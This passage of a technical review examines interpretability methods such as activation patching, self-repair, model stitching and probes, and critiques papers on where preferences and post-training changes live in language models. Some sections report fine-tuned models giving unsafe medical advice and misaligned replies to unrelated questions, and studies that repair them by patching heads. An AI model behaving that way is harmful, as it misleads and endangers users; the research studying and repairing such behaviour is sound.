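The features also influenced the model outside this game. Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined the differences in the classified features into one steering vector per layer and added it under neutral prompts. In the Trust Game, where a player can send money that triples on the way and hope to get some back, the model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2%. Subtracting the vector instead lowered it to 2.8%. The same vector barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it does not simply push all numbers up or down.

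This is strong evidence that a tiny fraction of the model's features can change how much it gives, but weaker evidence that deliberation is responsible. The System 2 benchmarks include a lot of arithmetic, and the answer in the Dictator Game is a number. One of the System 2 features the paper lists promotes the tokens "zero" and "0", and another promotes "split" and "50". Zero and 50 are obvious answers, so some of these features may lie close to the final output. The arithmetic puzzles don't settle this, because each has one right answer, and the model may have given it too high a probability for steering to matter.

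#### The order of the layers

System 1 features were more common in layers 13 to 20, and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26. This ordering shows where each kind of feature is relatively common, but it doesn't establish a hierarchy in which deliberation builds on quick intuitions. To show that the later features depend on the earlier ones, the researchers would have to patch the System 1 features and measure whether the System 2 features changed. They acknowledge that they have not fully worked out how the features interact.

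The patching results give this hierarchy little support. If the System 2 features were built mainly from the System 1 features, patching the System 1 group should also have changed giving by a large amount, but it changed giving by only one point. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the groups also differ in depth. A patch in layer 15 leaves the model many more layers than a patch in layer 25 to attend to the word "generous" again and undo the change. A random control group drawn from the same layers as each classified group would help separate the two explanations.

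The peak near layer 20 also depends on how the researchers chose the features. They compared the states only at the last token, which is the same in both prompts, so the difference there starts at zero. Features at the persona word, where the difference begins, were candidates only if they were also active at the last token. Because $A_i$ is not scaled by the size of the difference in each layer, the ranking favours layers where that difference is large.

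### Heads that carry a user's preferences

In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "preference" to mean a user's taste in writing, such as a taste for scholarly prose or casual posts. They study how a model adapts its writing to a user whose past texts are in the prompt. A model could follow that user's preferences perfectly whatever it would choose for itself.

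The researchers masked one attention head at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting a text that suited the user:

$$\text{score}(h) = \text{average of } \left(L_{\text{without } h} - L_{\text{intact}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. A positive score means that the model predicted the text better with the head than without it. For each user, only a few heads scored high, and these heads were mostly different for different users.

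That score alone can't distinguish a head that responds to the user's profile from one that the model needs for any fluent sentence, since masking either would make the text less predictable. A fairer score would subtract the loss from masking the same head when the prompt has no profile. The small overlap between users is evidence that these aren't heads the model needs for everyone, although noisy scores would also produce little overlap.

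The researchers also tried using the heads by running the model with and without them at each step and exaggerating the difference between the two sets of logits. Choosing random heads instead gave worse results, so the choice of heads mattered. But the benefits were uneven. With Llama-3-8B, the method was the best of four at writing news headlines and the worst at scholarly titles. When people compared 100 of its headlines with those of a rival method, they preferred its version 40% of the time and the rival's 34%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

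None of this shows that the same heads affect what the model itself prefers. To test that directly, one could mask them while the model chooses between a poem and an equation, with no user profile in the prompt, and check whether its choices change.

### Self-repair

Masking a head can also leave the output unchanged because another part of the network takes over its role. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this after the monster that grows new heads.

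"The Hydra Effect" used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, and replaced the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward block at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, when the attention output of layer 18 was replaced, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the model's original answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when the attention output supporting that answer was replaced. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

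McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small equation. A component has the value $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $f$ is the reaction of the rest of the network. In the case of erasure, $f = -x$, so later parts always cancel the component. In the case of self-repair, $f$ stays at zero while the component has its normal value, and becomes $u$ as soon as a researcher changes that value.

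With $u = 2$, removing the component gives these outputs:

| Reaction of the network | Output normally | Output with $x$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 2 | 2 |

Removing the component has no effect in the last two rows, but for different reasons. The component never influenced the output under erasure, whereas under self-repair it produced the whole output until the researcher removed it. Real repair is partial, and if it restored 70% of the lost output, the output in the last row would fall from 2 to 1.4. The component would then seem less than a third as important as it is. A head that carries a preference could look minor for the same reason.

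An earlier explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. Dropout can't fully explain them, because the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it.

#### Finding the backups

A backup that is inactive in the normal model looks just like a useless component, because removing either one changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), describes a way to tell them apart: remove the main components first, and then test the others again. If $S$ is the set of main components and $u$ is a candidate, the score is

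$$\text{score}(u) = E(\delta_{u \mid S}) - E(\delta_u).$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ from the intact model, $\delta_{u \mid S}$ is the change from removing $u$ when $S$ is already gone, and $E$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. A component scores zero if it is useless or matters equally in both conditions, while a backup scores high.

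The formula also shows why scores for single components fail to add up. With one main component $s$, the change in $u$'s effect is

$$\delta_{u \mid s} - \delta_u = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s,$$

which is the part of the joint effect that the two separate effects leave out. If removing either component does nothing and removing both lowers the margin by 2, this interaction accounts for all of the 2. With more components in $S$, the difference includes the interactions of $u$ with every combination of them.

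Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with the John and Mary sentences. Earlier work on this task had identified three main heads that copy the name and eight backups for them. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The effect of removing all eleven heads together was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

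The new score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When the researchers instead removed three other heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the figure for the same eight backups fell to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed. They also removed the main heads while holding the eight top-ranked candidates at their normal values, so they could not compensate. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the result for random heads varied widely.

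The evidence outside this well-known case is weaker. The scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. In eight other models, the method chose better heads to add to a partial set than random selection did. It also did better than a stronger baseline, adding the next heads of the same type, in five of the eight.

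The method also needs a set of main components to start from, so to study a preference, a researcher would first have to find heads whose removal weakens the choice, then repeat the search with those heads removed. If patching a band of layers recovers the preference but no single head in it seems to matter, a sensible first step is to remove the heads in groups.

### Directions that open an unused pathway

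Self-repair can hide a component that matters. Patching a single direction can produce the opposite error and make an unimportant component look important. If $v$ is a direction of unit length, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h_{\text{recipient}}\right) v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a two-dimensional example. Suppose a component's state is $(1, 0)$ in the donor run and $(-1, 0)$ in the recipient run. The first number differs between the runs, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second number is zero in both runs, though changing it would change the answer.

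Copying the whole state changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same. The donor and recipient differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, so patching along that direction adds $(1, 1)$ to the recipient's state and produces $(0, 1)$. The second number is now 1, a value it has in neither run, and the answer changes. The patch has this effect because it turns a difference between the prompts in the first number into a change in the second, although the model never connects the two.

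Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in the feed-forward block of layer 8 in GPT-2 small, again using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They trained one direction in the block and another in the residual stream to make the model give the wrong name. They repeated each patch with only the part of the direction that affects later steps. For the residual stream, they approximated this part as the one that the three name-copying heads use. In the table, 100% means the patch removed the right name's entire lead.

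| What they patched | Share of the lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that later steps read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that later steps read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

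Patching the whole block slightly increased the right name's lead, but patching one direction inside it cut the lead by almost half. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. The block has many directions with such a part, because it maps 3,072 internal values to 768 outputs and at least 2,304 dimensions are lost. The researchers could also train a direction with a stronger effect after giving the block random weights, which is hard to explain if the original direction reflects something the block had learned.

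#### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about a network's geometry. They also doubt that the feed-forward result is important, since the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers. They think the measure based on the lead can exaggerate a patch's effect. For example, a patch that lowers a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the lead but barely changes the model's output.

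That warning is valid when two answers are nearly tied, but GPT-2's average lead in this task was about 3.5 logits, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues note that several components often contribute to the same function, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

The other objection concerns the test that removes the unread part of a direction. It uses a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes

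$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The signal passes through the third number. If $x = 1$ in the recipient run and $x = 5$ in the donor run, patching the third number gives an output of 5. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ produces the hidden state $(3, 2, 1)$ and also gives an output of 5, although it leaves the third number unchanged.

Wu and colleagues apply the test to the direction for the third number, which everyone accepts as genuine. The part of this direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching with this vector gives only 1.8, so a genuine direction would fail the test. But the patching formula requires a vector of unit length, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it raises the output to 5, so the direction passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the failure worse. The misleading direction then passes too, because this network's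 output depends on only one direction in the hidden state. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions here, but for a different reason than the one they give.

Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, where rotating the axes swaps the roles of the two directions. Their case for GPT-2 is stronger because they also use evidence from the whole-block patch and the random weights. A whole block could score near zero because two useful signals inside it cancel, but that would not explain why random weights work too.

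A direction trained to flip a choice is therefore poor evidence of where the model normally makes that choice, especially inside a feed-forward block. The residual stream is safer to patch because no earlier signal at the same position can bypass the patch. The features in the altruism study have a further advantage, since their autoencoder learned them by reconstructing the model's states, not by changing its gifts. But giving a few hundred features their donor values while the rest keep the recipient's can still create a state that the model never reaches on its own.

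## Patching between a base model and its post-trained version

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. Later stages reward replies that people or other models prefer. For instance, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable. If the finished model avoids a harmful task that the base model would have chosen, one can ask which layers account for the change.

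Patching can address this question by using two models, instead of two prompts, as the donor and recipient. Both models process the same text. The researcher copies the post-trained model's state into the base model at some layer and measures how far the answer moves towards the post-trained model's answer, using the same recovery score as before. Copying the base model's state into the post-trained model tests whether the post-trained model loses the behaviour. Both patches rely on a direction in one model representing roughly the same thing in the other, which is usually true because post-training starts from the base model's weights.

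Without a contrast between prompts, the patch transfers everything that post-training changed, including tone and format. The base model must also be able to do the task, but it has had little or no training on chat markers such as the end-of-turn token, where patching most easily changed Gemma-3-27B's choice. Laubrock therefore compared models on plain prompts, and even then two Gemma 3 base models assigned only about a fifth to a quarter of the probability to the two permitted answers in one task.

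### A patch at every position joins two networks

Suppose a base model and its post-trained version each have layers 0 to 15, and a researcher replaces the base model's states after layer 8 with those of the post-trained model at every position. The base model's layers 0 to 8 no longer affect the answer, because its later layers compute only from the post-trained model's states. The result is a network with layers 0 to 8 from the post-trained model and layers 9 to 15 from the base model.

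Joining networks in this way is called model stitching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes the general form, which uses a fitted transformation to translate the lower network's states for the upper one. Researchers usually omit the transformation when they stitch a base model and its post-trained version. A stitched network that works well does not prove that the joined layers do the same job. In *Model Stitching* (2023), accuracy stayed high even when the copied state came from a later layer than the one it replaced.

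The two ends of the curve again follow from the architecture. At the input, the two models' word vectors are nearly the same, so a patch does almost nothing. After the last layer, only the final rescaling and the output matrix come from the recipient, so a patch should recover nearly the whole difference. The curve's height at layer 8, for example, reflects all the post-trained layers up to that point. Only the change in height from one layer to the next reflects a single layer's weights, and its size also depends on which model supplies the other layers.

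### A reported peak in the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, used this method to look for the effects of preference training in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. The donor was the Instruct version. Chaudhury took 80 prompts from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked one of two replies as better, and measured how strongly a model favoured the better reply:

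$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred reply and $y^-$ the rejected one. Copying the Instruct model's states into the base model, one layer at a time, raised this margin most in the middle layers and changed it little in early and late ones.

Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, −0.18. In another test, patching in a simplified version of the Instruct model's states built from four directions had nearly the same effect as patching in the full states. Chaudhury concludes that alignment is sparse, low-rank and localized in a mid-layer bottleneck.

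#### Problems with the peak

The peak at a middle layer does not show the effect of that layer alone. If the patch replaced the state at every position, as the description suggests, each point on the curve comes from a different combined network, which uses one model's layers up to the patch and the other model's layers after it.

The low effect in late layers is harder to explain. A patch after layer 15 should give the base model almost the same margin as the Instruct model. If it changed the margin very little, the two models must already have had similar margins, and the peak in the middle would be a property of the stitched networks rather than something the Instruct model has and the base model lacks. If the patch covered only some positions, the low effect would be easier to explain, but the curve would also depend on which positions were patched.

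Another problem is that log-probabilities summed over whole replies depend on length. Suppose a patch damages the model so that every token's log-probability falls by 2. If the rejected reply is 80 tokens longer than the preferred one, the margin rises by 160, even though the model is no better at distinguishing good replies from bad ones. The average scores in the low-rank test were about this large, at 160.3 for the full states and 161.6 for the simplified ones. The gain reportedly disappears when random activations replace the Instruct model's, which is evidence against damage being the whole explanation. Reporting each reply's log-probability per token would show whether damage combined with length differences produced the gain.

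Chaudhury also found that copying states from the Instruct model's run on the preferred reply raised the margin, while copying states from its run on the rejected reply lowered it. These states could carry a signal for preferred behaviour, but they also contain information about the words of the reply they were computed on. Copying them could therefore make those words more probable, whichever reply people preferred.

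#### Problems with the regression and the low-rank result

The LASSO coefficient is negative, so the predicted gain from patching was smaller for pairs where the two models' states were further apart at layer 8. We would expect the opposite if a larger change at layer 8 produced more preferred behaviour.

The single nonzero coefficient is also weak evidence of localization. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so the distances at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together. When several predictors contain nearly the same information, LASSO often keeps one and sets the others to zero, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. With only 80 pairs, the regression should at least be repeated on many random subsets to see how often LASSO selects layer 8.

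The paper gives conflicting figures for the low-rank result. The four directions' share of the variance is about 15% in the text but 0.986, or 98.6%, in the table, which is for layer 9, not layer 8. If the higher figure is right, it may be weak evidence about preferences, since a few directions with very large values dominate the activations of many transformers. Replacing the whole state with four numbers per token would also remove most of what distinguishes one word from another. If that is what was done, it is surprising that the score did not fall, which is another reason to suspect the score.

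A claim that post-training makes a low-rank change should be about the difference between the two models' states, because the Instruct model's states also contain what both models share. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests such a claim by patching a base model along the 16 main directions of difference at layer 18. The patched model reached about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. This result is about task accuracy, but the same method would work for preferences.

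Finally, the experiment does not isolate the effect of preference training. The text describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, while a figure labels it "DPO". Either way, the comparison covers every change made between the two released models. Chaudhury acknowledges that the study covers one model pair and a small part of one dataset. The study is a reasonable first attempt, but it does not show that layer 8 holds the preferences.

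### The four-cell test

A stitched network mixes two effects: what the post-trained lower layers produce, and how well the other model's upper layers can use it. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates them by running all four combinations of lower and upper layers. Let $U_B$ and $U_D$ be the states that the lower layers of the base model and its post-trained descendant produce, and let $L_B$ and $L_D$ be their upper layers. The margin is

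$$Y(U, L) = \text{logit}(t^+) - \text{logit}(t^-),$$

where $t^+$ is the token that the post-trained model prefers and $t^-$ the one that the base model prefers. Replacing the upper layers has one effect after the base model's lower layers and another after the post-trained model's:

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B).$$

The difference between them is the interaction:

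$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B.$$

If $C$ is near zero, the new upper layers work equally well on either model's states. If it is positive, they work better on states from the lower layers they were trained with.

An invented example shows why this matters for patching:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −2.0 |
| Base | Post-trained | −1.2 |
| Post-trained | Base | −0.4 |
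| Post-trained | Post-trained | +2.0 |

Here $\Delta_B$ is 0.8, $\Delta_D$ is 2.4 and $C$ is 1.6. Patching the post-trained state into the base model gives the third row and a recovery score of 1.6/4 = 0.4, so a researcher would attribute 40% of the change to the lower layers. Patching the base state into the post-trained model gives the second row and removes 3.2/4 = 0.8 of the difference, so a researcher would attribute 80% to them. The two figures differ by $C$ divided by the total difference. A positive interaction is a milder version of the AND case, in which a behaviour needs two components at once.

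#### What Zhou found

For each prompt, Zhou had both models generate text until their next tokens first differed, and used those two tokens as $t^+$ and $t^-$. The boundary between lower and upper layers was at about 60% of the depth. The main tests used the post-trained model's output matrix in all four cells, so that the matrix could not cause differences between cells.

| Comparison | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_D$ | $C$ |
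|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Mean of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained on mathematics. Its upper layers worked almost as well on the base model's states as on its own, and the small interaction was within the margin of error. In the instruction-tuned models, the upper layers had about three times as much effect on states from the same model's lower layers as on the base model's states, and the interaction was positive in all five model families, from +1.25 in Llama to +2.53 in Mistral. Replacing the upper layers made the instruction-tuned model's preferred token the most probable one in 51.3% of cases with that model's lower layers and in 22.3% with the base model's.

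These results make it hard to place instruction tuning's changes in the lower or the upper layers alone, since a good part of the effect requires both. The exact boundary between them does not seem to matter much. The mean interaction stayed positive as Zhou moved the boundary from 40% of the depth to the final block, though it fell from 1.80 at half depth to 0.34 at the final block.

Tulu is a series of models trained from Llama-3.1-8B, with a version released after each stage of training. The interaction was +0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, +1.73 after preference training with DPO, and +2.20 in the final version. Zhou doesn't attribute the increases to the individual stages. Each version first disagrees with the base model at different tokens, so the three figures partly measure different decisions and don't establish that preference training makes the upper layers depend more on the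 lower ones.

To isolate a cause, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical replies in four formats, such as plain text or JSON. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions, and the other received meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". Both learned the task almost perfectly. The codes raised the interaction in all six pairs of runs, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B compared with ordinary instructions. The same output behaviour can therefore depend on the lower layers to very different degrees, possibly because the base model's lower layers already represent "answer in JSON" but not "::DAX::". By analogy, training a model to avoid harmful tasks might mostly require changes to the upper layers if the base model already represents harm, while a preference based on an unfamiliar category might also require changes to the lower layers. Nobody seems to have tested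 this for preferences.

### Changing a representation or changing how the model reads it

Post-training could change an answer by changing how the model represents the text. It could also leave that representation unchanged and change the readout, which is how later computation uses the representation.

Consider the statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true. Suppose the state after the statement contains two numbers: whether the city and country belong together (−1, since they don't), and whether the whole statement is true (+1). If the answer is a weighted sum of the two,

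$$m = w_1(-1) + w_2(+1),$$

then a model with the weights (1, 0) has a margin of −1 and answers "False", even though the truth is available in its second number. Training can correct the answer by changing the weights to (0, 1), which is a new readout. It can also keep the weights and change the first number to +1, which is a new representation. The margin is +1 in both cases.

Laubrock tested negated statements in base models and their post-trained versions. A probe could read the truth of every negated statement in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models' own answers were much worse. Laubrock measured them with $d'$, which is zero when the answers don't separate true from false statements and negative when they tend to be wrong. It was 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, it rose to 3.36 in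 OLMo 2 and to 4.54 in Apertus, the highest value the test could show.

By itself, this looks like a change of readout. But a probe shows only that the information is available, so Laubrock also exchanged states between the two versions of each model at selected positions. At layer 16 of 32, copying the fine-tuned model's states at the positions after the statement repaired both base models completely. In lower layers, copying the states of the statement itself also helped, to very different degrees:

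| Model | Largest share of the repair from the statement's own states | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 82% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45% | 12 of 48 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 23% | 14 of 32 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% | 11 of 34 |

In OLMo 2, fine-tuning mainly changed the representation. The base model's upper layers gave mostly correct answers when given the fine-tuned model's representation of the statement. The result was similar when the question came after the statement, so the new representation did not depend on knowing the task in advance. In Apertus, most of the repair appeared at the positions after the statement, which better fits a change in how the model reads out the representation.

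The results for Gemma 3 4B show why patching in both directions is necessary. Copying the post-trained model's states of the statement into the base model repaired at most 19% of the base model's deficit. But when Laubrock copied the base model's states of the statement into the post-trained model at layer 11, $d'$ fell from 3.42 to 0.09. The new representation was therefore necessary for the repair but far from sufficient, much like a positive interaction in Zhou's test.

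#### Judging who wrote a text

In Laubrock's main experiment, fine-tuning made models worse at judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. On textbook summaries, sensitivity ($d'$) fell from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus. It also fell in OLMo 2, the model whose early-layer patches were discussed above.

From the middle of the network onward, the states after the text carried this change. At layer 16, copying them from the base version of Apertus into the fine-tuned version restored $d'$ to 0.41, while copying the text's own states left it near zero. In lower layers, the text's own states carried none of the change in OLMo 2, but in Apertus, copying the fine-tuned model's text states into the base model transferred 22 to 46% of it at layers 2 to 12.

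The null result for text states at layer 16 is weaker evidence than it seems, because later positions have already drawn on the recipient's own text states in earlier layers. As Laubrock notes, a successful patch after the text shows where the models differ at that layer, but not which computation produced the difference. Replacing the text's states at every layer up to a given depth would separate differences that come from those states from differences computed at later positions.

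Researchers can also use the released stages of these models to check the role of preference training. In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, the judgments of textbook summaries had changed by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and barely changed in later stages. Someone comparing only the first and last versions would have attributed the change to post-training as a whole or, if they labeled it carelessly, to preference training alone.

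#### Behaviour that travels with the prompt

If post-training changes the states of the prompt, the base model might show the new behaviour just from attending to those states. Loos and Eberle (2026) tested this in *KV-Cache Patching* with three models of up to 8 billion parameters and 12 kinds of fine-tuning. At every layer, they replaced the base model's stored keys and values for the prompt, which attention uses to access earlier tokens, with those from the fine-tuned model. The base model then generated its reply while attending to the replacements.

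Habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred, as did some broader dispositions. A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 7.2% of the time. The unmodified model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its replies were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's keys and values for both the prompt and the reply. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format generally did not transfer. They depended on the fine-tuned weights being active while the model wrote.

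Much of the effect came from a few tokens, especially those of the system prompt and the chat format. For the dispositions, the last token of the prompt mattered especially. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can write a behaviour into tokens that are the same in every training example. The end-of-turn token is a plausible place for this, but finding a preference there in Gemma-3-27B doesn't show that post-training put it there. The results may depend on the training method. Loos and Eberle used small, low-rank changes to the weights, and the models seemed to rely less on the stored states with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

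### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

Whole-state patches can't show which components carry a change, but patches to single components can be combined. In an exploratory study posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher combined such patches in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The patched-in activations came from the same model before that fine-tuning, so the "base" was already a trained assistant.

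The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward blocks. It first ranked them by how much the fine-tuning had changed them and tested the top 200 one at a time. It then added the most useful ones to a growing set, keeping each only if the model's medical answers improved without too much harm to its score on science questions. The search stopped at 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19. Another language model, which did not know which method had produced each answer, judged the results on 36 new medical questions:

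| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine-tuning | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| After the fine-tuning | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| After, with 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| After, with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

This is a large repair for such a small part of the network. A similar search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. On a multiple-choice test, the 17 heads moved the medical margin by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. But they also moved the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random set, so part of the effect may be a general change in how firmly the model answers. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used one random seed and few questions.

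According to the post, patching can repair the fine-tuned model but cannot corrupt a healthy one. The experiments do not establish this, because the corruption test added a single direction to the healthy model instead of copying in the 17 heads from the fine-tuned one. Copying those heads would be the proper test.

#### Where the change acts and where training wrote it

Training probably didn't store the bad advice in the 17 heads. According to the post, the fine-tuning acted on feed-forward blocks, and the components it changed most were not the ones that best repaired the model. Patching the heads can still help because a head's output can differ between two models even if its own weights are identical, since earlier layers send it different inputs. Copying in the healthy model's output then blocks the effect of a change made elsewhere.

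*Weight Patching* compares the two kinds of location directly. The researchers gave base and instruction-tuned Llama models the same instructions, such as to write only in capital letters. In one experiment, they copied the activations of single components from the tuned model into the base model. In the other, they copied the components' weights and let the base model compute its own activations. They scored both by how far the patch restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction.

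In Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to feed-forward neurons in earlier layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. Many of the earlier neurons that supplied the most important heads were the same ones that weight patching had found. For the best-matching head in each task, the overlap averaged 54%.

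This suggests that training made much of the change in early feed-forward blocks and that attention heads in the middle layers collected its effects. A middle-layer peak in an activation-patching curve is therefore poor evidence that preference training mainly changed the weights in those layers.

### Effects that neither model shows

Patching a state from one model into another can produce an effect that neither model shows by itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that the lower layers write a number along some direction and the upper layers multiply it by a weight to produce the margin. The base model writes 1 and multiplies by 1, while the post-trained model writes 3 and multiplies by 0.5.

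| Lower layers | Upper layers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1.0 |
| Post-trained | Post-trained | 1.5 |
| Post-trained | Base | 3.0 |
| Base | Post-trained | 0.5 |

Both hybrids score outside the range of the original models. Patching the post-trained state into the base model gives a recovery score of 4, which reflects a mismatch in scale rather than a very strong preference. Post-training changed the scale of the signal and adjusted the upper layers to match, but this hybrid combines the new scale with the base model's unadjusted upper layers.

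Laubrock found that some hybrids of the base and fine-tuned Apertus models scored outside the range of the two originals. On textbook summaries, the base model had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model had one of −0.04. A hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model reached 0.73, and one with its first eight layers from that model fell to −0.50. In total, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of the two original models. On factual statements, which both versions judged about equally well, 0 of 14 Apertus hybrids and 1 of 14 OLMo 2 hybrids did.

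So stitching does not always disturb a model. But the factual judgments were far from chance, while the judgments of the summaries were close to it, and a small disturbance can easily reorder nearly tied answers. Laubrock points out that the right control would be a judgment near chance that post-training had not changed. The same caution applies to weak preferences, since a small disturbance could reorder them too.

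Hybrids can also fail outright. In Loos and Eberle's task of turning sentences into a structured format, fine-tuned models that used the base model's keys and values throughout got stuck repeating themselves in 17 to 41% of replies. A score based on a single token might miss this failure.

Zhou tested whether post-training had simply rotated the activations by fitting a rotation between the two models' states on half of the prompts and applying it to the rest. The mean interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. A single rotation of the whole space therefore doesn't explain the interaction, but smaller mismatches like the one in the example still could.

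Another solution is to compare two hybrids with each other. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this for addition, where the digit to write depends on whether the previous column produced a carry. The researchers patched in the other model's state for the same problem, and then its state for a matched problem with the opposite carry:

$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}}).$$

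Both patches move activations from one model into the other, so subtracting one patch's effect from the other's removes much of the disturbance caused by mixing models. The test covered only 15 pairs of problems and found no simple pattern of each version's upper layers working best with its own lower layers.

The same design would suit preferences. With the poem listed first in the base model's prompt, the researcher could patch in the post-trained model's state from the same prompt, and then its state from the prompt with the poem listed second. If the second patch moved the margin further towards "B" than the first, that would show that the base model's upper layers can use the post-trained model's information about the choice. Because both patches mix the two models, comparing them would control for the general disturbance that mixing causes.

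## Checking a patching result with probes, steering and removal

Probes, steering and removal can help show what a patched state represents and whether the model depends on it. Gilg and colleagues used all three, along with patching, on Gemma-3-27B, and the results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Four tests of one preference

| Test | Tokens | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | End-of-turn | Readable from 2 to 59, best at 32 | Correlation with utilities rises from about 0.6 at layer 2 to 0.825 |
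| Steering | Both tasks | Works mainly from 17 to 26, best at 23 | Choice of the favoured task goes from about 1% to 99% |
| Removal | All | 23, 25 and 32 | 98 to 99% of choices stay the same |
| Patching | End-of-turn | Works from 28 to 34 | More than half of choices flip |

At a nearby token that introduces the assistant's reply, the probes did slightly better, with a peak of 0.835 at layer 29.

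Steering and removal both use the direction that the probe learned. If $w$ is this direction, scaled to unit length, they change a state $h$ to

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + c\,n\,w, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

where $n$ is the average length of the states at that layer and $c$ sets the strength. Gilg and colleagues steered the two tasks in opposite directions, using 150 pairs at layer 23 and $c$ between −0.06 and +0.06. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They settled on 0.06 as the limit after seeing the results, which would matter more if the effect were smaller.

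#### Why a probe works so early

A probe can predict utilities fairly well without detecting a valuation, because Gemma's preferences depend heavily on topic and a few words can reveal the topic. Gilg and colleagues trained a comparison probe on embeddings from the text encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It also predicted the utilities, though less well than the probe on Gemma's own states, and the gap widened on topics that neither probe had seen in training.

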